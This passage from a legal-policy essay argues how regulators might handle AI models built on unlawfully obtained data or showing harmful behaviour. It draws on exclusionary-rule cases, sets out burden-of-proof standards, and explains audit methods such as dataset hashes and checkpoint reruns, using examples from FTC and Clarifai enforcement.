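The last row shows the clearest case of a regulator accepting something like attenuation for a trained model. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could obtain personal data about the people in its training set, either by extracting it from the weights or by asking the model questions. The developer has to document this, and regulators can consider how well the model resists known attacks. Regulators can still punish the original breach, and in serious cases they can order a company to erase the dataset or the model.

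Under this approach, a company might be allowed to keep a face recognition model like Everalbum's if nobody could recover the users' photos from it, though scanning new faces would need a separate legal basis. The FTC made Everalbum delete its model regardless of whether anyone could recover the photos.

The Board's rule makes sense for a complaint about privacy, because data protection law exists to protect information about people. If the information is gone, using the model no longer threatens that interest. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Hudson* when it asked what the rule requiring police to wait at the door was meant to protect. But the Board's rule lets the developer keep any advantage it gained, so it does less to discourage other companies. It also doesn't address harmful behaviour, since an anonymous model can still give dangerous advice.

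In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the law to make it easier for companies to justify using personal data to develop AI. More training would then be lawful, so fewer models would need to be cleared, but the proposal wouldn't change how a developer clears one.

### When a developer's fault should count

Courts exclude evidence mainly to deter police misconduct, so it makes sense for them to treat a deliberate violation more harshly than an honest mistake. The same reasoning applies when a regulator takes away a model as a penalty. Wilf-Townsend describes how Amazon repeatedly discovered that it was failing to delete location data when customers asked, and each time failed to fix the problem. A stronger penalty might change how a company like that behaves, but it would have little effect on a company that a data supplier had deceived with forged licences.

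Fault has no such role when the complaint is about a model's behaviour. In the invented example, the developer may have bought the 6,000 bad answers knowing they were worthless, or a careful employee may have missed them. Either way, users get harmful advice a fifth of the time. A regulator that let the second model stay on sale because nobody was to blame would leave users exposed to the same harm.

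The developer's conduct can still matter as evidence. If a company hid where its data came from, a regulator has less reason to believe its logs or test results and should ask for more outside checking, even though hiding the source doesn't change how dangerous the model's behaviour is.

In *Nix*, the Court aimed to leave the police no worse off than if they had obeyed the law, which suggests a similar limit on penalties for developers. Deleting an entire model usually exceeds that limit, because the developer also loses everything it built from lawful data. A ban lasting as long as lawful development would have taken comes closer to it. If a developer would have needed eight months to license the books it stole, it could lose the use of the model for eight months and pay for the books. This may be too mild for deliberate or repeated violations, because a developer that expects to escape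 detection half the time would still gain on average. A regulator would then have reason to add a fine.

Excluding evidence also affects few people outside the trial, whereas thousands of businesses may depend on one model. This dependence is a good reason to prefer a gradual remedy when the only complaint is about how the developer got the data, but a weaker one when the model is hurting people, since those businesses may be passing the harm on to their customers.

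### Who should have to prove it

An author or a user normally can't see the training data or afford to retrain a large model. If they had to prove that a model still depends on T, they would nearly always lose. The burden of proof should therefore fall mostly on the developer, as it falls on prosecutors under *Kastigar*.

But a claimant ought to show some evidence first, or anyone could force a company to open its records just by accusing it. For unlawfully obtained data, it seems fair to require evidence that the developer trained its model on the data, or developed it from another model that was trained on the data. Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU must publish a summary of their training content, which may help claimants. For harmful behaviour, the claimant should only have to show the behaviour. A user who received dangerous advice should not have to prove which training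 example caused it.

The developer's burden of proof should then depend on what it wants. To keep a useful ability, it could meet the ordinary civil standard by showing that its account is more likely than not to be true. To keep selling a model after a serious fault, it should have to rule out any sizeable remaining risk, as in the equivalence tests described earlier, so an inconclusive experiment would count against it.

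This favours large companies, which can pay for retraining and lawyers. It also favours companies that keep good records. Small developers can do this too, because saving a list of datasets and a checkpoint from before each stage costs little compared with training. A developer that kept neither would often lose, which is harsh if it acted in good faith. Excusing missing records would be worse, because the easiest way to avoid liability would then be to keep none.

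### What an outside auditor could check

Mukherjee and Chang propose that the other side's lawyers and experts first inspect the developer's records under a confidentiality order. If the records don't settle the matter, a neutral expert appointed by the court would test the model in private and report only the conclusions. The developer wouldn't have to reveal its weights or methods to a competitor.

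The records would include cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the contents of files. Changing one character in a dataset changes its hash. If the developer deposited the hashes with someone else before training, an auditor could confirm that the files the developer provides later are the same ones it hashed then. The hashes couldn't prove that the developer trained the model on those files, or only on those files.

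An auditor could check that by rerunning parts of the training. Suppose the developer saved 200 checkpoints at regular intervals and claims to know exactly which examples it used between each checkpoint and the next. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the stated examples, and sees whether the result closely matches the next checkpoint. If the developer had secretly used other data in ten of the 200 intervals, rerunning 20 chosen at random would catch it about 66% of the time, and rerunning 60 would catch it about 97% of the time. Bad examples scattered through the whole run would be much easier to catch, because nearly every interval would fail to match.

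How much an auditor can establish depends on the access:

| Access | What the auditor could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | Whether the behaviour appears in many contexts | Where it came from, and whether an untested prompt would bring it out |
| The weights of both models | Whether one model started from the other's weights, and whether brief training brings a behaviour back | Whether one model learned from the other's outputs |
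| Data records and checkpoints | Whether the stated data produced the model | Whether another tainted model wrote some of that data |
| Data, checkpoints and enough compute to retrain | Whether the behaviour depends on T | Little, apart from statistical error and any tainted data that nobody has listed |

Few auditors will have the last kind of access, but they could supervise an experiment that the developer pays for. The auditor would set the margin, the test questions and the number of runs beforehand, and choose the random seeds only after the developer had submitted its code. Otherwise, a developer could train 200 models and report only the 96 that happened to support its case.

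Enforcement so far has relied on much less evidence. Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the OkCupid data, and told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted the models. When Reuters asked how many models there had been and how long they had been in use, Clarifai didn't answer. Any later Clarifai model that started from the deleted weights, or learned from their outputs, would still have the OkCupid photos in its lineage, and no one outside the company has the records to check whether any such models exist.
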